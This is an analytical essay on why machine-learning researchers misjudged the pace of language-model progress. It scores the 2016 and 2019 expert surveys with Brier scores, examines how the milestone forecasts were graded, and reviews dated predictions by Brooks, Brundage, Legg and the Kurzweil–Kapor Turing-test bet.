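# Why machine-learning researchers misjudged the pace of language model progress

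## What was forecast and how forecasts are scored

Since 2016, a series of surveys has asked people who publish machine-learning research when machines would be able to do particular tasks, such as writing Python code, folding laundry and proving theorems. Levermore (2023) compared the 2016 survey's forecasts with what AI could do by February 2023, and found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than respondents expected, while robotics and game playing had advanced more slowly.

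The popular account is that language models took experts by surprise. The blog Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that this was true of machine-learning researchers, most other people, and even superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on politics and economics. That may be right, but whether researchers tended to underestimate progress and, if so, why they did are separate questions. Answering either requires care about what people predicted, what happened, and how to compare the two.

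### Language models and benchmarks

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. To train one, engineers run enormous amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. The model can then answer questions, write and program, because a good continuation of a question is often its answer.

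In 2019, the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained on 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could do some translation, summarization and question answering, although nobody had trained it for any of those tasks. A forecaster who thinks of translation, essay writing and programming as separate engineering projects will give them separate timetables, but one training method was producing a little of each.

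A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, used to compare AI systems. MMLU, which recurs in the forecasting record, is a collection of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, drawn from sources such as practice tests for graduate-school admission. Random guessing scores about 25%, and Planned Obsolescence gives 89.8% as the score for expert-level performance in every subject. Benchmarks suit forecasters because nobody can dispute the score. They are less useful as a guide to what a model can do in an office or a laboratory, and MMLU's creators complained that models had beaten people on earlier benchmarks while still understanding language worse than people do.

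### Surveys, platforms and public statements

The 2016 survey put milestone questions to many researchers, asking when AI would be able to do specific tasks. For each task, respondents gave the number of years until it had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. For writing a high-school essay that would earn high marks, the median answers were two, seven and fifteen years.

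Those middle answers are median forecasts. When responses are ordered from earliest to latest, the median has as many answers before it as after it. If five researchers name 2020, 2023, 2026, 2040 and 2100, the median is 2026. Their average is about 2042, sixteen years later, mostly because one person said 2100. Extreme answers affect the median less, but it also hides disagreement. In this example, it doesn't show that the earliest and latest answers are eighty years apart.

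Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Hypermind post questions with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, collect many people's forecasts, combine them and score them once the answer is known. In 2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on Hypermind in which superforecasters predicted future scores on MMLU and on MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Platform forecasts are the easiest to score, but many of the forecasters are not AI researchers, so their errors are only indirect evidence of what researchers believed.

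Individuals also make public statements about AI progress, which range from precise to too vague to score. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, even his most skeptical academic colleagues would have agreed that AI solving the Clay Millennium Problems, a famous list of open questions in mathematics, would be the time to panic. This is useful evidence of what would have astonished them, but nobody can score it because it contains no date or probability. It is also a recollection from after the event.

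*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, makes a forecast that anyone can check. It predicts the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the best AI model will complete with a 50% success rate by the end of 2026. The median forecast is 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

### Scoring a probability

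Suppose a researcher gives an event a 30% chance and the event happens. Write the outcome as 1 (it would be 0 if the event had failed to happen) and square the gap between forecast and outcome: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Had the event not happened, the penalty would have been (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The Brier score is the average of these penalties over all of a forecaster's predictions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

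Lower scores are better, and a score of zero means complete confidence in the right answer every time. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, because the gap between forecast and outcome is always one half, and one half squared is 0.25. Picking probabilities at random does worse, scoring about 0.33 on average.

Squaring the gap removes any reason to shade a forecast. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the expected penalty is lowest when *q* = *p* and rises if the forecaster exaggerates or hedges.

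Calibration is a separate property, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 30% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 30% likely should happen. If 30% of the events on a list happen, a person who says "30%" for every item is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, without knowing which events are more likely. A score slightly under 0.25 is therefore weaker evidence of insight than it looks. Checking calibration also takes many forecasts. Levermore had 32 milestones, with only seven at the 50% level and one at the 90% level, too few to learn much about how often the respondents' confident forecasts came true.

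Survey answers have to be converted before they can be scored, because they come as dates and the Brier score needs probabilities. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 10% chance of writing good Python code within three years and a 50% chance within ten. Levermore checked the forecast at five and a half years, a point for which they had given no probability, and rounded down to 10%. Because the milestone had been reached, the penalty was 0.81. Drawing a straight line between the two points gives about 24%, and a penalty of about 0.58. Rounding down raises the penalty when a milestone has been reached and lowers it when it hasn't, so the choice of method can change the score considerably.

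Whether a milestone was "feasible" is also hard to judge, because outsiders can see only what laboratories have published, and a laboratory might have been able to do something it never attempted. Levermore's count of milestones reached is therefore probably too low.

### What happened, by date

These are the main outcomes against which to read the forecasts.

- February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2. It wrote passable text about half the time on familiar subjects, and sometimes described fires burning under water. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, a record for a machine, against more than 92% for people.
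- May 2020: OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a much larger successor. It scored 44% on MMLU when that benchmark appeared in September, while most other models did little better than guessing, as Planned Obsolescence recounts.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which put a language model in front of the general public. The writer Derek Thompson notes that the best model of the time could finish tasks of about 30 seconds, such as answering a multiple-choice question.
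- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4. Its MMLU score, according to Planned Obsolescence, was 86.4%, within a few points of the expert mark.
- July 2025: a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for pre-university students. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report 35 points out of 42, graded by the contest's own coordinators. OpenAI announced the same score that week.
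- September 2026: AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth force acts on it. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found it some 88 hours after the effort began.
- November 2026: the mathematician Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release.
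- November 2026: the evaluation organization METR published its latest time horizons for AI models, the work of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who cites the news site The Information.

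The last of these, the time horizon, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve of success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this figure does not describe how long a model can work by itself, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also warns that the human times are those of a newcomer to the project, so someone who knew the code well would need less. The tasks have answers that a computer can check, and Faisal reported that the same models still fell short of people on open-ended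 work that calls for judgment.

The two mathematical results show how much a forecast's wording can matter. At OpenAI, people chose the problem, divided the agents into groups and passed the best ideas between them. Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof from a simpler setting toward the full problem, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A prediction that AI would help to prove the Riemann hypothesis has therefore come true, but on this evidence a prediction that AI would prove it unaided has not.

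### Telling a systematic error from a few bad misses

About one in ten events forecast at 10% should happen, so when one does, the forecast wasn't necessarily a mistake. People remember and write about the ones that happen. A collection of famous wrong predictions is therefore weak evidence of poor forecasting, because whoever assembled it went looking for wrong predictions.

Surprise is also not enough to show that a forecaster was poorly calibrated. The author who gave a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was surprised within weeks, when a new model reached about 12 hours, up from about five. By November the reported figure was about a work week. If that means 40 hours, it is well above the median and close to the level that the author had given a 20% chance of being passed. The comparison is rough, because "about a work week" is imprecise and METR had by then added much longer tasks.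 The forecast was too low, but one such result proves little, since even a well-calibrated forecaster should see an outcome that high about one time in five.

Forecasting errors are systematic when they tend to go in the same direction. Without systematic error, about half the outcomes in a full set of forecasts, chosen before anyone knew the answers, should arrive before their median dates and half after. Ten independent outcomes would then all arrive early only about one time in a thousand. But outcomes in AI are seldom independent. The same language model may pass the essay, programming and question-answering milestones within a few months, and a forecaster who missed all three may have made a single mistake about language models. Evidence from different years and different groups of forecasters therefore counts for more than a long list of tasks that one model passed at about the same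 time.

Timing can also make forecasts look biased when they are not. Suppose a 2016 survey predicted an achievement for 2060. If it came in 2026, the forecast is already known to be too cautious, but if it will come in 2090, nobody will know for decades that the forecast was too optimistic. Counting only achievements that have happened therefore makes past forecasters look too cautious. The remedy is to include every forecast whose date has passed, especially those for tasks that have still not been done.

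Levermore tested whether respondents were consistently too pessimistic or too optimistic by multiplying every forecast waiting time by the same factor and recomputing the Brier score. If they had been consistently too pessimistic, shortening all their times should have improved the score. For the 2016 survey, neither shortening nor lengthening the times improved it. But because the test adjusts all the forecasts together, forecasts that were too slow on language and too fast on robots can offset each other, hiding both errors. A fair test has to score the language forecasts separately, even though that leaves fewer forecasts to judge by.

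## What researcher surveys before 2020 got right and wrong

Four pre-2020 surveys of AI researchers' expectations give enough detail about the sample and the questions to judge the answers. In two of them, researchers predicted only when machines would match or surpass people in general, and it is too early to tell whether most of those predictions were right. The 2016 survey and its 2019 successor also included questions about particular tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems, which provide most of the useful evidence.

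### Who answered and what they expected

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 poll of four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Of the 549 people polled, 170 replied. They estimated the years by which there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

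The response rate was 65% among attendees of the general-AI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had helped to host, compared with 29% among the most cited authors and 10% among members of the Greek association. So 72 of the 170 answers came from people who had gathered because they thought general AI worth pursuing. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2040, the earliest of any group, while the most cited authors' median was 2050.

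Respondents also picked the research approaches they thought would contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of artificial neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%), the three that together produced language models.

Müller and Bostrom also summarize an older poll in which 21 people at a 2009 conference on general AI gave 2030 as the year by which AI had an even chance of passing a third-grade school exam. GPT-4's near-expert score on MMLU in 2023 suggests that this estimate was at least seven years too late, even though the audience was hopeful about AI.

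Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, distrusted polls of this kind and organized his own in March 2016. The main American AI association asked 193 of its Fellows, whom it had honored for long and significant work, a single question about when we would achieve superintelligence. The可 question defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' page *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

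The answers are too coarse to refute Bostrom, though Etzioni took them as a refutation. "More than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the year 3000, and respondents could choose it whether or not they were worried. The computer scientist Stuart Russell chose it, and he and Allan Dafoe then argued against Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Only the ten-year forecast can be checked so far. No Fellow expected superintelligence in that period, which ended in March 2026, and they were right, since even in November the best models still fell short of people on open-ended work.

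The 2016 survey had a much better sample. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The invitation didn't mention the survey's subject, to avoid attracting only people with strong views. Most respondents were academics. The survey kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061, though respondents gave far later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks.

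The survey was unusual for its list of 32 milestones, of which each respondent saw a random four. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a milestone to reach given probabilities of success, and the other half gave the probability of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers in both forms.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated the exercise in late 2019, some months after GPT-2 appeared, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences, received 524 replies and used the forecasts of 296. They asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is a slightly easier milestone. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060, almost the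 same as the 2058 they calculated for the 2016 survey by the same method. They also surveyed the earlier respondents again. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people this may be chance.

Forecasts for the milestones moved in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues asked when each would be "achieved and made public", a harder test than "feasible", yet the forecasts for 13 of the 18 repeated milestones still moved earlier. The forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America, moved 29 years earlier, to 2031. The forecast for writing a *New York Times* best-selling novel moved 25 years earlier, and the one for producing publishable theorems moved 12 years earlier. But researchers who expected the milestones early were no more likely to expect human-level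 machine intelligence (HLMI) early. The accuracy of the milestone forecasts is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of the HLMI forecasts, which attract far more attention.

Both surveys also divided their respondents among many questions, so few people answered each one. According to Zhang and colleagues' breakdown, the 2016 median for Python code in the "years until" form came from 17 people, and the one for StarCraft from 12. For the Putnam competition, 18 people gave 50% dates between five and 1,000 years away, and the middle half of the answers ran from 11 to 65 years. The median was 35 years, or 2051, but the answers varied too widely to call it a consensus.

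### Levermore's score

Levermore graded the 32 milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a milestone as feasible if a laboratory could do the work within a year, so the scoring covers forecasts for the first five and a half years. Levermore estimated that AI had reached 10 milestones, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15. The researchers' answers implied about nine, which Levermore calculated by giving each milestone a rough probability based on those answers (four at 5%, fourteen at 15%, six at 30%, five at 55%, two at 80%, one at 90%) and adding them up.

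The ten successes were writing Python code, answering three kinds of questions, explaining a program's moves in a game, transcribing speech, sorting long lists, grouping images of unfamiliar objects, making a video of a scene from a new angle, and winning at poker.

One version of the post gives a Brier score of 0.21, and the other, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023), gives 0.19. The better figure to use is 0.21, because it matches the score calculated from the published table of grades. A single grade could explain the difference, since the table gives 0.19 if explaining game moves is counted as a failure.

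Six milestones account for about 70% of the total penalty. AI reached all six, but Levermore's method assigned the researchers a forecast of only a 10% chance for each. Four involve writing text or code, one involves transcription, and one involves video.

Levermore's test of shifted dates gave the scores below. The 1.5-times test multiplies or divides each forecast time by 1.5, so an even chance of reaching a milestone within ten years becomes an even chance within fifteen years, or within six years and eight months.

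| Change to every forecast time | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 (0.26 in the post's summary) |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| As the researchers gave it | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

The original dates scored better than every shifted set. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random, and the score worsened to 0.31. This suggests that respondents had some idea of which tasks would come first, although Levermore tried only one shuffle.

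### The same test, field by field

Levermore's table is detailed enough to test the fields separately. Eleven of the milestones involve text, translation or code, if explaining game moves is counted, and ten are games or physical tasks for robots. Linear interpolation between the stated probabilities gives the forecast chance that each milestone would be met within five and a half years, and the sum of those chances is the number of milestones the researchers expected to be met by then.

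| Field | Milestones | Expected | Reached | Brier score | Brier score after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, translation and code | 11 | 2.7 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.27 (times 1.5 times shorter) |
| Games and robots | 10 | 4.1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 (times 1.5 times longer) |

The language forecasts scored worse than always guessing 50%. Shortening their predicted times improves their score, while the forecasts for games and robots improve with longer times. Multiplying all the times by the same factor helps one group and hurts the other, which is why Levermore's test showed nothing to correct. Four of the remaining eleven milestones, which cover images, speech, music, mathematics and physics, were met, compared with an expected 2.4.

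These are small numbers, and the outcomes are not independent. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that five of the 32 were first reached by a single system, ChatGPT.

### Where the graders disagree

Alexander graded the same list in 2023, comparing each milestone with the year by which researchers had given it a 50% chance. Six milestones came before that year, and six came later or were overdue. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, and it had not. Alexander called the accuracy "mind-boggling", though the 2022 survey's answers to the same questions dampened his enthusiasm.

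The even split is approximate, because at least seven milestones were late by the dates in Alexander's own table. The split follows the same pattern as the calculation above. All six early milestones involve text, code, speech or video. Of the five that were overdue and still unreached, three involve video games, one is folding laundry, and one is phone banking.

Alexander and Levermore agree on 31 of the 32 verdicts. They disagree about the high-school history essay, which had to be good enough for high marks and able to pass a plagiarism detector. Alexander counted it as done in 2023, the median forecast year. Levermore, who counted only what someone had shown in public by February 2023, did not count it. The forecast year is also debatable, because 2023 is the median from the "years until" form of the question, while Grace and colleagues' combined figure was 2026.

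Zhang and colleagues graded earlier and more strictly. By January 2022 they found that AI had reached two of the 2016 milestones, compared with an expected 3.9, though any number from one to seven would have been consistent with the forecasts. The two were Texas hold 'em, where Pluribus beat top players in 2019, and Atari video games, where Agent57 beat a human benchmark in March 2020. Levermore and Alexander both counted the Atari milestone as not reached, but they did count Python code, which Alexander dated to 2021 and Zhang and colleagues left out.

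A few such decisions can change how accurate the whole survey appears. If Levermore had counted the essay, the Brier score would have been 0.24. Counting translation too would have raised it to 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. But Levermore rounded probabilities down, which exaggerates the penalty in these cases. Linear interpolation puts the essay forecast at about 38%, whereas Levermore's method treated it as 10%.

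### The forecasts at ten years

The ten-year mark passed in May and June 2026, so the answers from the other half of the sample can now be checked. The table lists them beside the median dates. "Contested" marks milestones where graders disagree or the wording leaves real doubt. For some milestones, the last published verdict is from 2023.

| Field | Milestone | Year of 50% chance | Chance within ten years | Outcome | Evidence |
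|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and code | Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 50% | Early, 2021 | Alexander; Levermore agrees that AI reached it |
| | Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 40% | Early, 2022 | Same graders |
| | Explain a program's moves in a game | 2026 | 30% | Early, 2022 | Same graders |
| | Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 25% | Contested; on time, 2023 | Alexander counts it, Levermore did not in February 2023 |
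| | Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2023 | 50% | Contested; not by early 2023, very probably since | Both graders said no in 2023; models have improved greatly |
| Mathematics | Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 5% | About 25 years early | Inference from perfect olympiad scores in 2026 |
| | Prove publishable theorems routinely and alone | 2066 | 5% | Contested; largely reached in 2026 | AI has proved major open problems, with people choosing them |
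| Games | Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | On time, 2019 | Pluribus; all three gradings agree |
| | Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2021 | 70% | Late; not by 2023 | AlphaStar reached the top 0.15%, per Zhang and colleagues |
| | Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 90% | Late; not by 2023 | Alexander |
| | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 50% | Contested; early, 2020, or not by 2023 | Zhang and colleagues count Agent57, the others do not |
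| Robotics | Fold laundry like a shop worker | 2021 | 55% | Late; not by 2023 | Alexander |
| | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 30% | On time, April 2026 | Inference from a half-marathon |

**Language and code.** The ten-year probabilities for the eleven text milestones add up to 3.9, so researchers expected AI to reach about four of them. It has reached at least six, including the essay milestone, which only one grader doubted, a month before GPT-4 came out. Translation would make seven. Even if AI still cannot do any of the other four, such as writing a best-seller or deciphering an unknown language, the researchers' Brier score is just under 0.25, about the same as answering 50% to every question, and each further success would make it worse.

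Forecasts for the essay task depended heavily on how the question was asked. The half of the sample that gave dates put a 50% chance on success within seven years, which looks prescient. The other half, who gave probabilities, put only a 25% chance on success within ten years, which looks much too cautious.

The 2019 respondents repeated the error on code even though they had seen GPT-2. Their median estimate was an 8% chance that AI would write good Python code within one year and a 40% chance within five, and it took about two. They were again too optimistic about Angry Birds, giving AI a 50% chance of reaching that milestone by late 2022. Apart from the people Zhang and colleagues contacted again, the two surveys had different respondents, so the quirks of one sample probably do not explain the pattern. However, many of the forecasts are judged against the same outcomes, so the surveys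 are not fully independent tests.

Researchers' forecasts were least accurate in mathematics, where they gave AI a 5% chance of matching the best undergraduates at the Putnam competition, for a penalty of 0.90. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and that AI agents had proved or disproved more than a dozen open questions by August. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann results followed in the autumn. A system that can do this can surely match the best undergraduates at the Putnam, whose problems have known solutions, although the olympiad is a different contest.

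The theorem milestone is harder to grade because it requires AI to work "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. People chose the Navier–Stokes problem, and a mathematician steered the search for the Riemann proof. Planned Obsolescence also reports several readers' objection that AI agents could not yet explain their results well enough to write the journal paper themselves. A strict grader could still consider this milestone unmet. But in 2016 the median researcher gave the full milestone an even chance of being met within 50 years, and AI did the proving, which looked like the hardest part, within ten years.

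**Games and robotics.** By 2023, AI had already missed the forecast dates for StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry. The ten-year forecasts for these tasks could still prove right if AI mastered them between 2023 and mid-2026. For the 5 km race, the researchers' median date was 2026. In 2025, 21 humanoid robots entered a half-marathon in Beijing and six finished (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). A year later, a robot steering itself won in 50:26, against a human record of 57:20 (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026). At that pace, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, while the fastest people need more than twelve and a half.

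So the claim that they were too optimistic about robots needs narrowing. Robots have also improved quickly at running short distances. In August 2026 a humanoid ran 100 meters in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, and within days the robot record had fallen to 8.86 seconds, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). But Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that people who build robots consider sprinting the easy part. A robot can run fast without the fine hand control needed to fold a shirt, a soft object that keeps changing shape.

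The researchers also ordered the tasks poorly, as milestones they expected soon were only somewhat more likely to be reached than those they expected later. Grace and colleagues' combined forecasts put 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years and 12 later. AI has reached at least nine of the 20 and at least four of the 12: the new-angle video, the explanation of game moves, the 5 km race and, by inference, the Putnam competition.

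### How far "feasible" limits the finding

A task could count as feasible even if no laboratory had attempted it, so a forecast may have been right even if nobody has done the task. When AI does a task in public, we know the task was feasible by then, and perhaps a year earlier.

Angry Birds is the clearest case of a forecast that may have failed for lack of effort. Zhang and colleagues point out that academic groups with modest computing power had won the annual AI competition in most years, and that large companies may never have put real effort into it. The organizers suspected instead that the game did not suit deep learning, and nobody knows which explanation is correct. In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat all but about one in 700 players on the European server in 2019, and another year of work might have been enough to beat the rest. Lack of effort is a weaker excuse for the laundry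 forecast, since a machine that folded clothes as fast as a shop worker would have had buyers.

The wording of a milestone can also disqualify an apparent success. For the Python milestone, respondents had to assume that the system was given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. A language model trained on public code has already read many sorting programs. A grader who thinks this breaks the rule would not count one of the clearest early successes. Most of the other text milestones have no such condition, so respondents' forecasts about language would still be wrong even if the Python milestone were excluded.

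The evidence that researchers underestimated progress in language and mathematics comes mostly from tasks AI has done. The evidence that they overestimated progress in games is weaker, since it comes mostly from tasks nobody has shown AI doing, in some cases perhaps because nobody tried. If StarCraft, Angry Birds and the 20-minute Atari test were feasible by early 2023, Levermore's count would rise from 10 to 13, against an expected nine. The errors would then no longer cancel, and the 2016 researchers would have been too cautious overall.

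## Predictions by individuals and forecasting platforms before 2020

Survey respondents did not have to defend their answers, but a few people made forecasts about AI under their own names before 2020. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage later graded their own forecasts in public. Forecasting platforms keep similar records of predictions by crowds. A prediction is worth grading if it has a date, an outcome that someone can check, and a record from the time, and most of what people now remember experts saying lacks at least one of these.

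### Two skeptics

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. In most of them, Brooks predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In the eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the list has held up well but was a little too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 had thought it very pessimistic.

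Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would grow out of work already published. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, since they became famous in 2023 and build on a paper from 2017. But he admits that he had no idea it would be language models, and at the start of 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release, he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Language models are also neural networks with many layers, so a strict grader could say that nothing has yet gone beyond deep learning.

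Brooks also predicted a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. In January 2026 he marked this as too optimistic, because language models had no real memory of past events. A more generous grader might count the prediction as correct, since ChatGPT had been able to save notes between conversations since 2024.

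By mid-2026, only 19 of Brooks's predictions were still open, after he settled seven more ahead of their dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Two of those seven were about robots. The open predictions include an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse (no earlier than 2030) and a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog (no earlier than 2048).

A "no earlier than" prediction is correct if the event has not happened before the given date, so anyone who chooses late dates will score well. Brooks expects to mark his predictions about people on Mars as "not wrong", even though he now considers them wildly optimistic. His list also contains nothing about translation, essays, programming or mathematics, so he could miss the largest development in his field without lowering his score.

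The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is a better-known skeptic, but his predictions are much less well documented. In a 2023 interview quoted by Planned Obsolescence, he recalled expecting "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind". He then described watching computers translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry, and said the pace had caught him completely off guard. His reversal is believable, because people rarely invent their own mistakes. But he was recalling the expectation from memory, without a date, and "remotely like a human mind" is too vague to check. Hofstadter had also argued that neural networks did not understand language, but that is a claim about how they work, not a forecast of what they would be able to do by a given date.

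### Three people who expected speed

Brundage began in May 2016 by extending a graph of AI scores on several dozen Atari games. He predicted that by the end of the year the median score would reach 190% to 250%, where 100% is the level of a professional tester. One DeepMind system scored near the bottom of that range and another near the top.

Brundage published a list of forecasts for 2017, with a probability for each. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than he would have scored by assigning 50% to every forecast. That score includes a minor forecast he had said he would leave out, and without it the score for the other 11 is 0.21. His probabilities implied that about eight of the 11 would come true, and seven did, which is decent calibration as far as 11 forecasts can show.

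All four of Brundage's wrong forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. He gave a 70% chance to superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, a hard Atari game, and 70% to an impressive advance in transfer learning, which is applying what an AI system learned on one task to another. He gave 60% to speech recognition being essentially solved, a milestone that Alexander dates to 2022, and 60% to a deep-learning program finishing in the top three of a StarCraft tournament, where the best such program came fourth. The form of the forecasts partly explains the direction of the errors, because a forecast that a score will exceed some level cannot be wrong by being too cautious. Brundage also blamed himself for trusting a few optimistic experts and for assuming that a fashionable subject was about to produce results.

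Brundage's forecasts based on graphs were more accurate. He had given a 60% chance that the best median Atari score in 2017 would fall between 400% and 500%, and it was 434%. But Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped with the grading, pointed out that the top-scoring system used far more computing power than earlier ones. With comparable resources, the best score was about 223%. The trend continued because researchers used more computing power, and Brundage's graph had not separated the effect of this from that of better methods.

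One forecast, a 50% chance that AI would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, was still open when he wrote the review. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional player MaNa that year, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*. Adding that result leaves the score at 0.21.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a bolder forecast in a blog post at the end of 2011. He gave the arrival of roughly human-level AI a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. Its most likely year was 2025 and its average was 2028, so the even-chance date fell between them, in 2026 or 2027. The forecast has not failed, although its most likely year has passed. Whether it is coming true depends on what "human-level" means, since the best models can now prove major theorems but still fall short of people on open-ended work. If human-level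 AI arrives within the next few years, Legg will have been much closer than the 2016 survey, whose combined forecast for its own, stricter standard was 2061.

In Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *By 2029 no computer*, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicts that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bets that one will. In a Turing test, a computer tries to pass as a person in a text conversation. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the terms quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges conduct 24 hours of interviews in all, and only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which runs the betting site, can decide the winner.

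The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor is still open. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters who would win. In October 2025, they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. Kapor could still win if the models fail the test, or perhaps if nobody organizes it in time.

### Why a list of wrong quotations proves little

These five people are not a representative sample. Each is remembered for a particular reason, which for many quoted experts is that they were wrong.

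Readers cannot tell from ten mistaken quotations whether AI researchers as a group were biased toward slow forecasts. Suppose 200 well-known researchers each name a year by which some AI achievement is as likely as not, and the group has no bias, so 100 forecasts turn out too slow and 100 too fast. After ChatGPT, a journalist who wants ten embarrassing quotations about how far off AI was has 100 to choose from. If the group had been biased and 150 of the forecasts were too slow, the journalist would have more choice, but the article would look the same.

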